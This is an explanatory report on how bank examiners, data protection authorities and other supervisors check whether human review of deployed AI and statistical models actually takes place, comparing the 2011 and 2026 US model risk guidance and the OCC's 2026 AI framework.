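# How supervisors verify claimed human oversight of deployed AI

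## What a claim of human oversight means and who checks it

Human oversight of AI means that people review, approve, monitor or stop what an AI system does. Banks, hospitals, government agencies and AI companies commonly say they practise it. The people affected usually cannot tell whether this is true, so supervisors have to check. Supervisors are public officials who can ask for records, question staff and visit the premises.

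Even a modest claim of human oversight is hard to check. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its bank examiners on banks' use of AI. The OCC announced the framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026), using a term for AI that it adopted from a recent executive order. In a footnote on the first page, the OCC disclosed that it had used AI to help prepare the document and described the content as "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human".

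There is no particular reason to doubt the footnote, but it doesn't name the person or describe what they changed. Someone verifying it could look for saved drafts, which would show the machine's text and the person's edits, and for a signature or email recording approval. Reviewing matters most, but it may leave no record. If one person read every page closely and found nothing to correct, and another scrolled to the end and pressed a button, the two files would look the same.

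A claim that a person reviewed the output also leaves open how much of it they read. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), written for the state's own agencies, accepts that checking a sample may be enough review for repetitive work such as converting scanned pages into text. An honest claim of review could therefore mean that a person looked at only a fraction of the output. Oregon also wants the reviewer to be able to say, before release, "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me". This establishes who is responsible, but a reviewer who had only skimmed the text could say it sincerely.

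### The parts of the claim

Claims of oversight tend to arrive as a single sentence. It helps to take the sentence apart, because evidence for one part is often no evidence for the next. Someone who says that a person oversees an AI system may be asserting any or all of the following:

- A reviewer exists. Somebody has the job, and the organisation can name them.
- The reviewer looked at the case. A log of who opened which file bears on this, though an open file is not a read one.
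- The reviewer understood it, which takes knowledge of the subject, of the system's weak points and of whatever facts the system lacked.
- The reviewer was free to disagree, with the time to do so and no penalty for it.
- The reviewer changed the outcome when the system was wrong.

What it means to have "looked" depends on the person's role. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two roles that the OCC distinguishes in its framework. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors a running system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The OCC's footnote is a human-in-the-loop claim about one document. A bank makes a human-on-the-loop claim when it says an employee watches an automated payments system, ready to halt it, and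 the question then is whether the employee was paying attention when it mattered.

The second arrangement can fail even when the person has every formal power. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the European Union's own institutions handle personal data, recounts the crash in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). US crash investigators faulted both the driver and Uber, whose system did too little to make sure she was watching the road.

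People with formal authority to override an AI system may not be free to use that authority in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each would get. Advisers had the authority to override its recommendations. According to the EDPS, they also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An inspector who asked only whether advisers had the authority to override the system would have missed these obstacles.

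Australia's Robodebt scheme failed at a different point. Between 2016 and 2019 it compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and generated debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review. Management had set performance targets that rewarded volume, which discouraged careful review. Approving a system's output without considering the case is known as rubber-stamping. The EDPS judged that the staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system.

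These failures fit an account by Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- causal power, the ability to affect what the system does;
- epistemic access, or knowing enough about the system and the situation;
- self-control, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) glosses as acting autonomously and keeping one's attention;
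- fitting intentions, which come down to wanting to do the job properly.

The Uber driver lacked the third and, on the EDPS's reading, the Robodebt staff lacked the fourth. When the EDPS restates the list, it replaces self-control with "agency", the operator's ability to override the system when appropriate. This small change matters for checking because an inspector can read a document in which an employer grants authority, but has to find out in some other way whether a particular person stays alert through the fourth hour of a shift.

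Even a diligent reviewer can go wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows the output is wrong. Unlike a rubber-stamper, a reviewer with this bias does consider the case, so an inspector might catch rubber-stamping from a record of the time spent on each file but would learn little about automation bias from it. Experiments can measure how strong the bias is and what reduces it, but it is hard to diagnose from the outside. The EDPS's classic example is a risk assessment tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to help officers judge whether a suspect would reoffend. Its evidence is that officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation, which careful officers with an accurate tool would also have done.

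The same problem affects the last part of the claim, that reviewers change outcomes when the system is wrong. Suppose a system gets 98 cases in 100 right. A reviewer who approves everything unread ends up with 98 correct decisions, and one who catches every error ends up with 100. The only evidence that distinguishes them is in the two cases the system got wrong, and nobody knows beforehand which cases those are.

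The override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the recommendation, does not by itself show whether oversight is effective. A rate of zero could mean that the system is excellent or that the reviewer is not paying attention. A high rate is not reassuring either, because the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a need for frequent human intervention as a sign of deficient design and a reason to keep the system out of use until it is fixed. To interpret the rate, a supervisor needs to know how often the system was wrong and whether reviewers overrode it in those cases.

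### Whether a control would work, and whether it did

Auditors faced a version of this problem long before AI. One thing they assess is design effectiveness, which is whether a control would work if people followed it as written. Suppose a restaurant requires the first cook in each morning to read the fridge thermometer, write the temperature on a sheet, and throw the food away if it is too warm. To judge whether this rule would keep customers safe if the cooks followed it, an inspector can ask whether the thermometer is accurate, whether the limit is low enough, and whether a junior cook can throw out a day's fish without phoning the owner.

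Whether anyone read the thermometer each morning is a separate question. Operating effectiveness means that people carried out the control, and that it worked, over a stated period. A sheet with ninety entries of 4°C doesn't prove this, because one cook could have written them all on the last day of the quarter.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of US listed companies, makes this distinction in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing a company's financial controls. To test design, the auditor asks whether a control would prevent or detect material errors if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. To test operation, the auditor checks whether the control is operating as designed and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence that the design test assumed. For federal agencies,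 including the OCC, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, draws a similar distinction in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which separates designing, implementing and operating a system of controls.

The PCAOB also ranks the kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough. Documents rank fairly high. A written procedure is good evidence of a control's design because it lays down most of that design, and an auditor can usually settle the rest by following one transaction through the company from start to finish. A record that the control was carried out is weaker evidence of operation, because the person whose diligence is in question often wrote it. A system log is better than a ticked box, just as a thermometer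 that stores its own readings would be better than the sheet, but the log would show when a reviewer clicked "approve" and not what they were thinking.

Human review of AI output is a demanding control to test under AS 2201, which requires more evidence as the risk attached to a control rises. Factors that raise this risk include reliance on an individual's performance, complex judgement and changes in the volume of work. All three may be present at a bank where people approve thousands of AI-drafted decisions. Testing over a longer period provides more evidence. A control can still be effective despite a single lapse, though an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

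Repeating the control, the strongest test on the list, is also weaker here. The inspector who reads the fridge thermometer repeats the whole control. An examiner who re-reviews a loan file and agrees with both the AI and the human reviewer learns that the decision was probably right, but not whether the reviewer read the file.

The EU's institutions can use the EDPS checklist to assess themselves. Some items concern the design of oversight, such as written roles, a job description that mentions overriding the system, and a cap on each operator's workload per shift. Others could produce evidence about how oversight operates, such as a record of every override, an audit of a fixed share of decision logs (10% is the example given), and deliberately injected anomalies to measure how accurately and how fast operators respond. The EDPS does not intend the list as a formal test of compliance, so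 a completed checklist is still only the institution's description of itself.

### Three kinds of supervisor

Bank examiners come closest to a permanent presence. OCC examiners supervise national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks, and the agency's handbook, *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), describes good supervision as "ongoing and dynamic". Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*, they examine each national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary, without needing a complaint first. The same statute lets them look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath.

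Bank examiners can inspect more than they can order a bank to change, and their power to order changes shrank in 2026. They usually do so through a matter requiring attention, a formal and normally confidential demand that a bank correct a deficiency. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) lets examiners issue one only for an actual violation of a banking or related law, or for imprudent conduct that has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to, or threatens the deposit insurance fund with a material loss. For lesser weaknesses they can offer "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), two days before the OCC issued its AI framework. An examiner who finds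 reviewers approving an AI system's output without checking it may therefore be unable to make the bank stop, unless the practice breaks one of those laws or risks material financial harm.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises the companies that make medical devices, including software that reads scans or warns that a patient is deteriorating. Many of these products need its permission before they go on sale. Afterwards, its investigators can inspect the manufacturer's premises at reasonable times, and an investigator who finds problems leaves a list of observations, known as a Form 483. The FDA can follow up with a public warning letter, ask a court to seize products or stop production, and in serious cases order a recall. But the person overseeing a medical AI system is usually a clinician in a hospital, and the FDA does not regulate how clinicians practise. It is therefore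 well placed to judge whether a product's design lets doctors catch its errors, but much less able to find out whether they catch them in practice.

Data protection authorities enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) against almost every kind of organisation. The Dutch authority's 2025 guidance on human intervention, for example, applies to all sectors, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Authorities can open an inquiry on their own initiative, but they usually act late, often after a complaint from someone affected by a decision. They can then order the organisation to hand over information, enter its premises, ban it from processing personal data and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR restricts decisions that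 rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can avoid this restriction by showing that a human took a meaningful part in the decision, so it has a strong incentive to claim that one did.

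## What bank supervisors expect of people who oversee models

From April 2011 until 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors' main text on how people should check a bank's models was SR 11-7, named after the number on the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, issued it jointly with the OCC. The supervisors then replaced it with a shorter text on the same topics, so examiners no longer apply it. SR 11-7 is still useful for judging claims of human oversight because it set out what a person needs to find fault with a model and get it fixed.

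### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method, system or approach that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be partly or entirely expert judgement, as long as the output was quantitative.

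A credit-scoring model is a clear example. Suppose a bank that makes car loans uses one to estimate the chance that an applicant will fall three months behind on payments within two years. The bank approves everyone below 2%, refuses everyone above 8%, and sends the rest to a loan officer. The Federal Reserve and OCC identified two ways such a model can cause harm. It may be wrong, perhaps because of bad data or a programming mistake. Or it may be sound but misapplied, as when a bank builds a score from records of its branch customers and then uses it on people who apply through car dealers.

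The guidance divided managing these risks into three parts, starting with development and use. The people building a model were to state its purpose, show that their data suited it, and test where the model broke down.

The second part was validation, which means checking that a model performs as intended. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter to banks in its district, lists three elements. Validators checked whether the design made sense, whether the bank was still using the model properly as customers and markets changed, and whether the model's predictions came true. If the car-loan score predicted that 3% of a group would fall behind and 6% did, the third check would expose the error, but only after two years. Banks were also expected to review each model at least once a year.

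The third part was governance. Directors and senior managers set the policy, and internal auditors assessed whether the whole arrangement worked. The bank kept an inventory of its models, along with documents detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and where it was weak.

The OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says that national banks "should ensure" their practices are consistent with the guidance. "Should" is weaker than "must", but the banks had good reason to comply because the OCC examines them.

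### Effective challenge as questions about a person

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A supervisor can ask about each of these for a named employee.

Say the car-loan bank names Karen Doyle as the validator of its credit score. Her incentive to report a problem depends on whether she helped build the score, whether the head of car lending sets her bonus, and whether that bonus grows with the number of loans. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected people to have a stronger incentive to challenge a model when they were further removed from its development, and when pay and company culture supported such challenges. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco said validators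 should generally be staff who neither built nor use the model and who have no stake in whether it passes. Developers could do some of the validation, but an independent person had to review that work critically and add to it.

Even if Doyle is independent, she could miss the flaw if she can't rerun the model and explain why it scores two similar applicants differently, or if she doesn't know that its data came from branch customers while most applications now come from dealers. A statistics degree would help her analyze the scores, but it wouldn't help much with spotting the change in applicants, which takes knowledge of how the bank sells loans.

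The best evidence of Doyle's influence is probably what happened the last time she objected. The Federal Reserve and OCC said that influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation and backing from senior management. A job description can establish her authority, but her stature and backing show in how other people respond to her. If she once recommended that the bank stop using the score on dealer applications, and the bank stopped a month later, she evidently had enough of all three. If her memo got no reply for a year, her job description would be poor evidence of her influence.

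These questions don't cover the loan officer who decides the applications between 2% and 8%. Effective challenge applies to the model as a whole, so a bank can practise it well while its loan officers rubber-stamp individual cases. A claim that "a person reviews every borderline application" needs separate evidence.

SR 11-7 warned about people in the loan officer's position, whom it classed as model users. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that users' feedback could be valuable, but that their criticism might be weak if the model had little effect on their own results, or if changing it would hurt their business line or be difficult. The agencies added that users tend to notice only the parts of a model that affect their own performance or pay, and are less likely to question a result that favours them. A loan officer who earns commission, for example, will question a score that blocks a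 loan but accept one that is too generous. A bank could therefore show an examiner a respectable override rate even if nearly all the overrides turned refusals into approvals.

The three conditions in SR 11-7 overlap with the four that Sterz and colleagues proposed for effective oversight in general. Influence is close to causal power, competence is close to epistemic access, and good incentives make fitting intentions more likely. SR 11-7 has no counterpart to the fourth condition, self-control, which includes staying attentive. That omission makes sense for a validator, who may spend weeks on one model and can take breaks, but it is serious if the test is applied to an employee who watches a live payments system, because that job consists mostly of staying attentive.

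### What changed on 17 April 2026

The replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC adopted the same guidance through Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, also adopted it. The OCC also withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

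The new guidance is aimed at fewer banks than the 2011 text, which covered banks of all sizes, with lighter treatment for those that used a few simple models. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also apply to smaller banks with unusually many or complex models. The FDIC adopted the 2011 text in 2017, and a footnote in its version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), generally excused banks with under $1 billion. If the car-loan bank has $12 billion in assets, it was covered in March 2026 but probably no longer was in May.

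The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model. A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. The agencies removed mathematical theories from that list. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that applies none of the listed theories. The car-loan score still counts as a model, but a rule that refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year probably doesn't, even if it rejects more applicants.

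The agencies also stated that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This principle was already in the regulations they cited, but it is now in the guidance itself. Under a footnote, supervisors may still respond to violations of law, or to unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. Suppose an examiner finds that Doyle reports to the head of car lending. The examiner can't criticise the bank just for falling short of the guidance, and would have to connect the reporting line to a violation or an unsafe practice. Since November, the OCC's rule on matters requiring attention has set a strict standard for that.

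Finally, the agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending messages or moving money, saying that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI remain covered, including a credit score built with machine learning. But SR 26-2 does not apply to a language model that summarises each borderline application for the loan officer, or to an agent that asks applicants for missing payslips and then approves the loan. The Federal Reserve leaves the bank to determine suitable controls for these tools through its own risk management and governance practices. The old definition also fit such tools poorly, because a written summary is not a quantitative estimate.

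For models that are still covered, the standard for the people who check them also changed:

| | SR 11-7 (2011, superseded) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides effective challenge | "objective, informed parties" | "objective experts" |
| What they need | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to effect change |
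| Who validates | Generally staff who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result | No particular position; quality depends on rigour "rather than on organizational structure" |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how it changes |
| Criticism from users | Valuable, but may be weak, narrow and self-interested | Valuable |

The Federal Reserve has kept competence and influence largely unchanged, but it has replaced incentives with independence and dropped the remarks about pay and company culture. It still mentions conflicts of interest between reporting lines, such as those of developers and validators, but treats them as a matter for the bank's governance.

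Examiners can check a validator's structural independence more easily than the quality of a review. An examiner can find out in ten minutes who sets Doyle's bonus, but judging whether her review was rigorous means reading it closely, with enough expertise to notice what she left out. There is still a decent argument for caring less about structure, because a separate validation department can produce reviews that nobody learns from, while a colleague of the developers who knows the data may quickly find the real flaw. The 2026 wording arguably gives a more accurate description of what matters, but it gives an examiner less to check.

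I would put more weight on the loss of the warning about users.

Most people who approve AI outputs in a bank are users in this sense. The old guidance gave examiners a reason to ask whose interests these users' corrections served. The new guidance only encourages "constructive engagement" with users.

### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic AI

In April the three agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request gathers comments from banks and the public and imposes no duties. The following month, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the law firm Goodwin took the OCC's regular report on risks to banks as a hint that guidance on AI governance was coming.

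On 4 November the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, the framework that calls AI "super intelligence". The OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, which makes it the counterpart to the April guidance. It has sixteen components, grouped under six pillars:

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
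| Risk | What follows if its output or action is unfit | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What could prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Cybersecurity; privacy; compliance; data governance; model risk management; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
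| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain failures and recover | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Human review appears twice, as a control that can stop a bad action and as a way of keeping someone responsible for the system. Evidence that the review works belongs under assurance. Auditors make a similar distinction between design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. A bank could have a well-designed approval step under the control pillar but no evidence under assurance that anyone carries it out.

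The framework lets banks choose between approval in advance and live monitoring. According to Morrison Foerster, the amount of human involvement may depend on factors such as the potential consequences, the system's autonomy, how easily the bank can reverse an action, and the volume of work.

These factors make the case for prior human approval stronger for the car-loan agent's payments than for its document requests. If the agent pays $40,000 to a dealer on a forged application, the bank may never recover the money, whereas an apology is usually enough if it asks an applicant for a payslip the bank already has.

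An employee can read twenty applications a day with care, but not 20,000. At that volume, a single mistake can be repeated thousands of times within hours, so human involvement matters more even though a person can no longer read each case. The bank will be tempted to move from approving each decision to monitoring the system just as the stakes rise. If it keeps the approval step without hiring more reviewers, its staff may end up approving decisions they haven't properly checked.

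A bank may also sort its uses of AI into risk tiers, and the framework includes an illustrative method for doing so. Morrison Foerster lists factors that could affect the classification, including the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers, the sensitivity of the data and the permissions the system holds. Technical sophistication matters less, and in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. The April guidance looks odd beside this example because it excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, regardless of what that software is allowed to do.

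The OCC also allows a bank to base its risk classification partly on "the degree of human oversight". This is reasonable if the oversight is real, because a good reviewer makes a system safer. But a bank that reports close human review could place a system in a lower tier, and examiners, who are supposed to concentrate on the more material uses, would then have less reason to check that claim. Examiners should therefore ask for evidence of human review in the uses where it did the most to lower the tier.

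None of this binds a bank. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The wording is accordingly softer than in 2011, when the OCC wrote that banks "should ensure" consistency with its guidance. It now writes that the intensity of a bank's controls "could increase" with the potential consequences of failure. Examiners can use the framework to decide what to ask about a human reviewer, but a bank that answers poorly has not breached it.

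### A proportionate change or a gap

The FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* states that the April revision aims to tailor model risk management to a bank's size, complexity and use of models. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell likewise describes a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach. There is some evidence that the earlier guidance burdened small banks. The OCC notes in its April bulletin that in 2025 it had to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

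Another argument for this view is that caution can do harm. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* contrasts SR 11-7, which was designed to reduce the risk of using bad models, with its successor, which recognises the risk of not using models. A bank that keeps a crude rule because validating a better score would take a year may refuse loans to people who would have repaid them. The successor guidance excludes generative AI, but the article does not treat this as permission to neglect it. The guidance supports that position, since the agencies still expect banks to govern the tools it leaves out.

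American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* takes the opposing view, that the agencies removed a standard from the systems that most needed one. It objects that SR 26-2 does not specify what replaces the old expectation for generative and agentic AI. It predicts that examiners will still ask a bank what its effective challenge is, and that the bank will have to work out an answer for itself. As a warning, it notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, yet both collapsed amid accounting fraud.

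The more convincing view depends on the system. Proportion seems right for a simple credit score at a small bank. The bank will find out within a couple of years whether its borrowers repaid, and a yearly review by an independent specialist may cost more than it saves. The case for a gap is stronger for language models and agents. Between April and November, the OCC's examiners had neither model risk guidance that covered these systems nor a framework written for them. They now have the framework, so they know better what to ask, but banks still have no agreed standard for what makes a reviewer good enough.

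Banks may keep to the old standard out of habit. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the earlier guidance, and a bank that has spent fifteen years building a validation team is unlikely to disband it immediately. But a bank that keeps an independent validator voluntarily can later drop her, perhaps when profits fall.

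### The British comparison

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles (SS1/23) in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They were written for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Their definition of a model is broader than either American one because it allows the output to be qualitative. A language model's summary of a loan application could therefore count. The principles also ask for independent validation that provides effective challenge, combining two expectations that the American agencies have loosened.

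The principles also call for a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk management. This gives a supervisor a named person to question from the start, although that person may be several levels senior to anyone who reads a loan file. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, similarly put more weight on overall accountability than on a human in the loop. An accountable executive has a strong reason to check whether reviewers are doing their job, but still needs a way to do so.

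## How a bank examination tests whether human review took place

Suppose the car-loan bank tells its examiner that a loan officer reviews every application with a credit score between 2% and 8%. Two sets of procedures show how an examiner might check this. The OCC published a booklet on model risk for its examiners in August 2021 and rescinded it on 17 April 2026, so it describes only how examiners worked until then. The FDIC issued a shorter module of 36 procedures in October 2025. Its reference list cites SR 11-7, which the agencies have since replaced, and it is unclear whether FDIC examiners still use the module in that form.

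Both agencies were mainly interested in how a bank manages its models, so their procedures focus more on the validator than on the loan officer. Neither set of procedures has a step called "human review". But an examiner can ask either person most of the same questions, and at each stage could notice a review that was documented but not actually done.

### Before the visit

An examination starts with scoping, or deciding what to look at. Under the OCC's booklet, examiners read the previous examination's working papers, the bank's audit reports and the list of unresolved problems. They also asked managers what had changed since the last visit, including staff, sales channels and volumes. The OCC told examiners that they would seldom need to perform every procedure. A claim of human review could therefore go untested if nothing during scoping drew attention to it.

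Comparing the time reviews require with the staff hours available may be enough to draw an examiner's attention. Suppose the car-loan bank had 400 borderline applications a month before it began lending through dealers, and now has 2,400. If a proper review takes twenty minutes, the work has grown from about 133 hours a month to 800. Four loan officers working 160 hours a month each have only 640 hours, even if they do nothing else.

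The examiner then sends a request letter listing the documents the bank must produce. If the letter asks for "evidence of human review", the bank will probably send its policy and a few well-annotated files. The examiner would learn more from the complete system log for a quarter, the duty rosters for the same months and the loan officers' performance targets. The bank made these records for its own purposes, before it knew what the examiner would want, and would struggle to make them consistent afterwards. For example, it would need to explain an approval logged under the name of an officer who was on holiday that day.

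### Inventories, policies and minutes

The OCC suggested that a bank's model inventory include each model's owner and users, its actual or expected use, any restrictions, and the dates of past and planned validation. FDIC examiners also look for models in use that are missing from the inventory, and ask management why they were left out. At the car-loan bank, an examiner can compare the inventory's description of the score with what the software does. If the inventory describes the score as advice to a loan officer, but the software releases the money whenever nobody objects within an hour, the review is optional in practice, even if the policy requires it.

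The FDIC next has examiners compare a sample of the bank's practices with its policies, so they look at what people did as well as what the policies require. The module also has them check whether any model that failed validation is still in use. A bank might have a good reason to keep using such a model for a while, but if it has none, the failed validation had no effect.

Committee minutes can show whether anyone senior questioned a model. The OCC expected well-documented minutes to reflect whether directors knew the relevant facts, deliberated on significant issues and challenged the analysis when necessary. Minutes that record a committee approving thirty validation reports in forty minutes, with no questions, suggest that no one challenged the analysis. But minutes can be wrong, since a secretary may leave out a real argument or add a line about "robust discussion" to a meeting that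 had none.

### Interviews and a live case

Examiners interview people partly to find out whether those people could have done what the documents claim. The OCC's booklet had examiners consider whether validators knew the business that used the model, had explicit authority to challenge its developers, and were paid for the quality of their validations. The FDIC suggests reading validators' résumés. It also asks whether validators have an incentive to withhold findings and whether the bank's culture puts undue pressure on them to pass models.

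An examiner can ask a loan officer about the last time she disagreed with the score, what she noticed and what happened next. This is better than asking whether she reviews each case, because she will usually say yes. An officer who reads the files can usually remember a disagreement, and the file should confirm her account. The examiner can separately ask her manager how many decisions he expects from her in a day. If he says 25 and the log shows 120, either he or the officer misunderstands the job.

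In a walk-through, the examiner follows a single case as an auditor would. This is particularly good at exposing flaws in the design of the review process. Sitting beside the loan officer, the examiner may find that her screen shows the score but not the payslips, or that approving takes one click while refusing takes a written reason and a supervisor's code. A walk-through is much weaker evidence of how she works on other days, because almost anyone reads carefully when an examiner is watching.

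### Testing individual decisions

The most direct test is to pull completed applications and look for signs that someone considered them. The OCC's booklet reserved this kind of checking for "verification procedures", which examiners used only if substantive concerns remained that might have a material adverse effect on the bank. Otherwise, they sampled model documentation and validation reports. Examiners could therefore learn a good deal from an ordinary examination about whether the bank had sensible arrangements for review, but they relied heavily on the bank and its auditors to establish whether people followed them.

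An examiner who pulls files can compare the time of each decision with the time the officer opened the documents. Two hundred approvals between 4:40 and 5:00 on the last Friday of the month would be hard to defend, as would identical notes on files with nothing in common. Loans that went bad within weeks are worth checking separately, because some of those files will contain a warning that a reader should have noticed, such as a payslip showing half the income on the application.

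The FDIC module has a version of this test for validators. Examiners determine whether they found any critical problems that the validators missed, and whether anyone understated the severity of a finding so that a model could pass. If an examiner takes two days to find a serious flaw that the validator missed in two months, that is good evidence against the validation. Finding no flaw is weaker evidence in its favour, because the model may have been sound.

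Both agencies also look at overrides, mostly to check that they are justified. The OCC wanted banks to analyse the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out, and it had examiners assess whether the bank's view of its override rate was reasonable. The FDIC looks for reasonable support when a bank replaces a model's results with expert judgement. These are sensible precautions against staff who ignore a good model on a hunch, but they do less to catch staff who always follow a bad one, because those staff produce no overrides to analyse.

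Examiners can borrow a better method from the OCC's advice on software that looks for money laundering. A bank can't check that software against actual outcomes, because nobody ever learns how much laundering took place. The OCC described testing the software by sampling transactions that did not set off an alert and checking whether any should have. To test the human reviewers in a similar way, an examiner would sample the alerts they closed.

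### Auditors and findings

Examiners can't repeat all of a bank's checks, so they build on the work of its internal auditors. The OCC's booklet had them assess whether the auditors were independent, skilled and of sufficient standing, and whether they tested that staff carried out procedures as specified. This saves time, but a weak audit can mislead the examiner. Examiners can see what the auditors tested by reading their working papers. An auditor who recorded only that 60 out of 60 files bore a loan officer's approval has confirmed that someone clicked a button for each file, but not that anyone reviewed it. If the papers instead record that the auditor reopened the files and found three approvals that the documents didn't support, the auditor was testing the review itself.

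At the end of the examination, OCC examiners rated the quality of the bank's risk management as strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak. They discussed their findings with management, obtained commitments to fix problems where necessary, and wrote up any matters requiring attention.

### What examiners ask about AI in 2026

Three unnamed people told Reuters that by June 2026, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening (*Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, The Daily Record). All three said supervisors were focusing on human oversight, "kill switches" that let a bank shut a system down, and who has the authority to intervene. One said AI comes up in every bank examination. The supervisors were gathering information and had not begun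 to restrict particular uses.

A kill switch is easier to verify than a review because the bank can demonstrate it. The examiner can ask who is allowed to stop the payments agent at three in the morning, call that person, and watch staff shut down a test copy. A successful drill shows that the bank can stop the system when told to, but not whether anyone on duty would notice that something had gone wrong.

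The OCC's November framework gave its examiners a fuller list of topics, but Schroeder (2026) reported in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that examiners should not treat AI as a unique risk. He added that banks typically follow such guidance closely even though it isn't legally binding.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them small, and seven weeks earlier, in September, their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, had released a similar guide to the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The guide covers generative AI, which the federal guidance of April had left out (PYMNTS, 2026, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*). Some states had already acted on their own. In January, Michigan's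 Department of Insurance and Financial Services (2026) told the firms it regulates what kinds of AI records it might request in an examination.

Publishing the questions lets a bank prepare its answers. This is a small problem when the examiner wants a log for the previous six months, but a larger one when a well-written policy would count as an answer.

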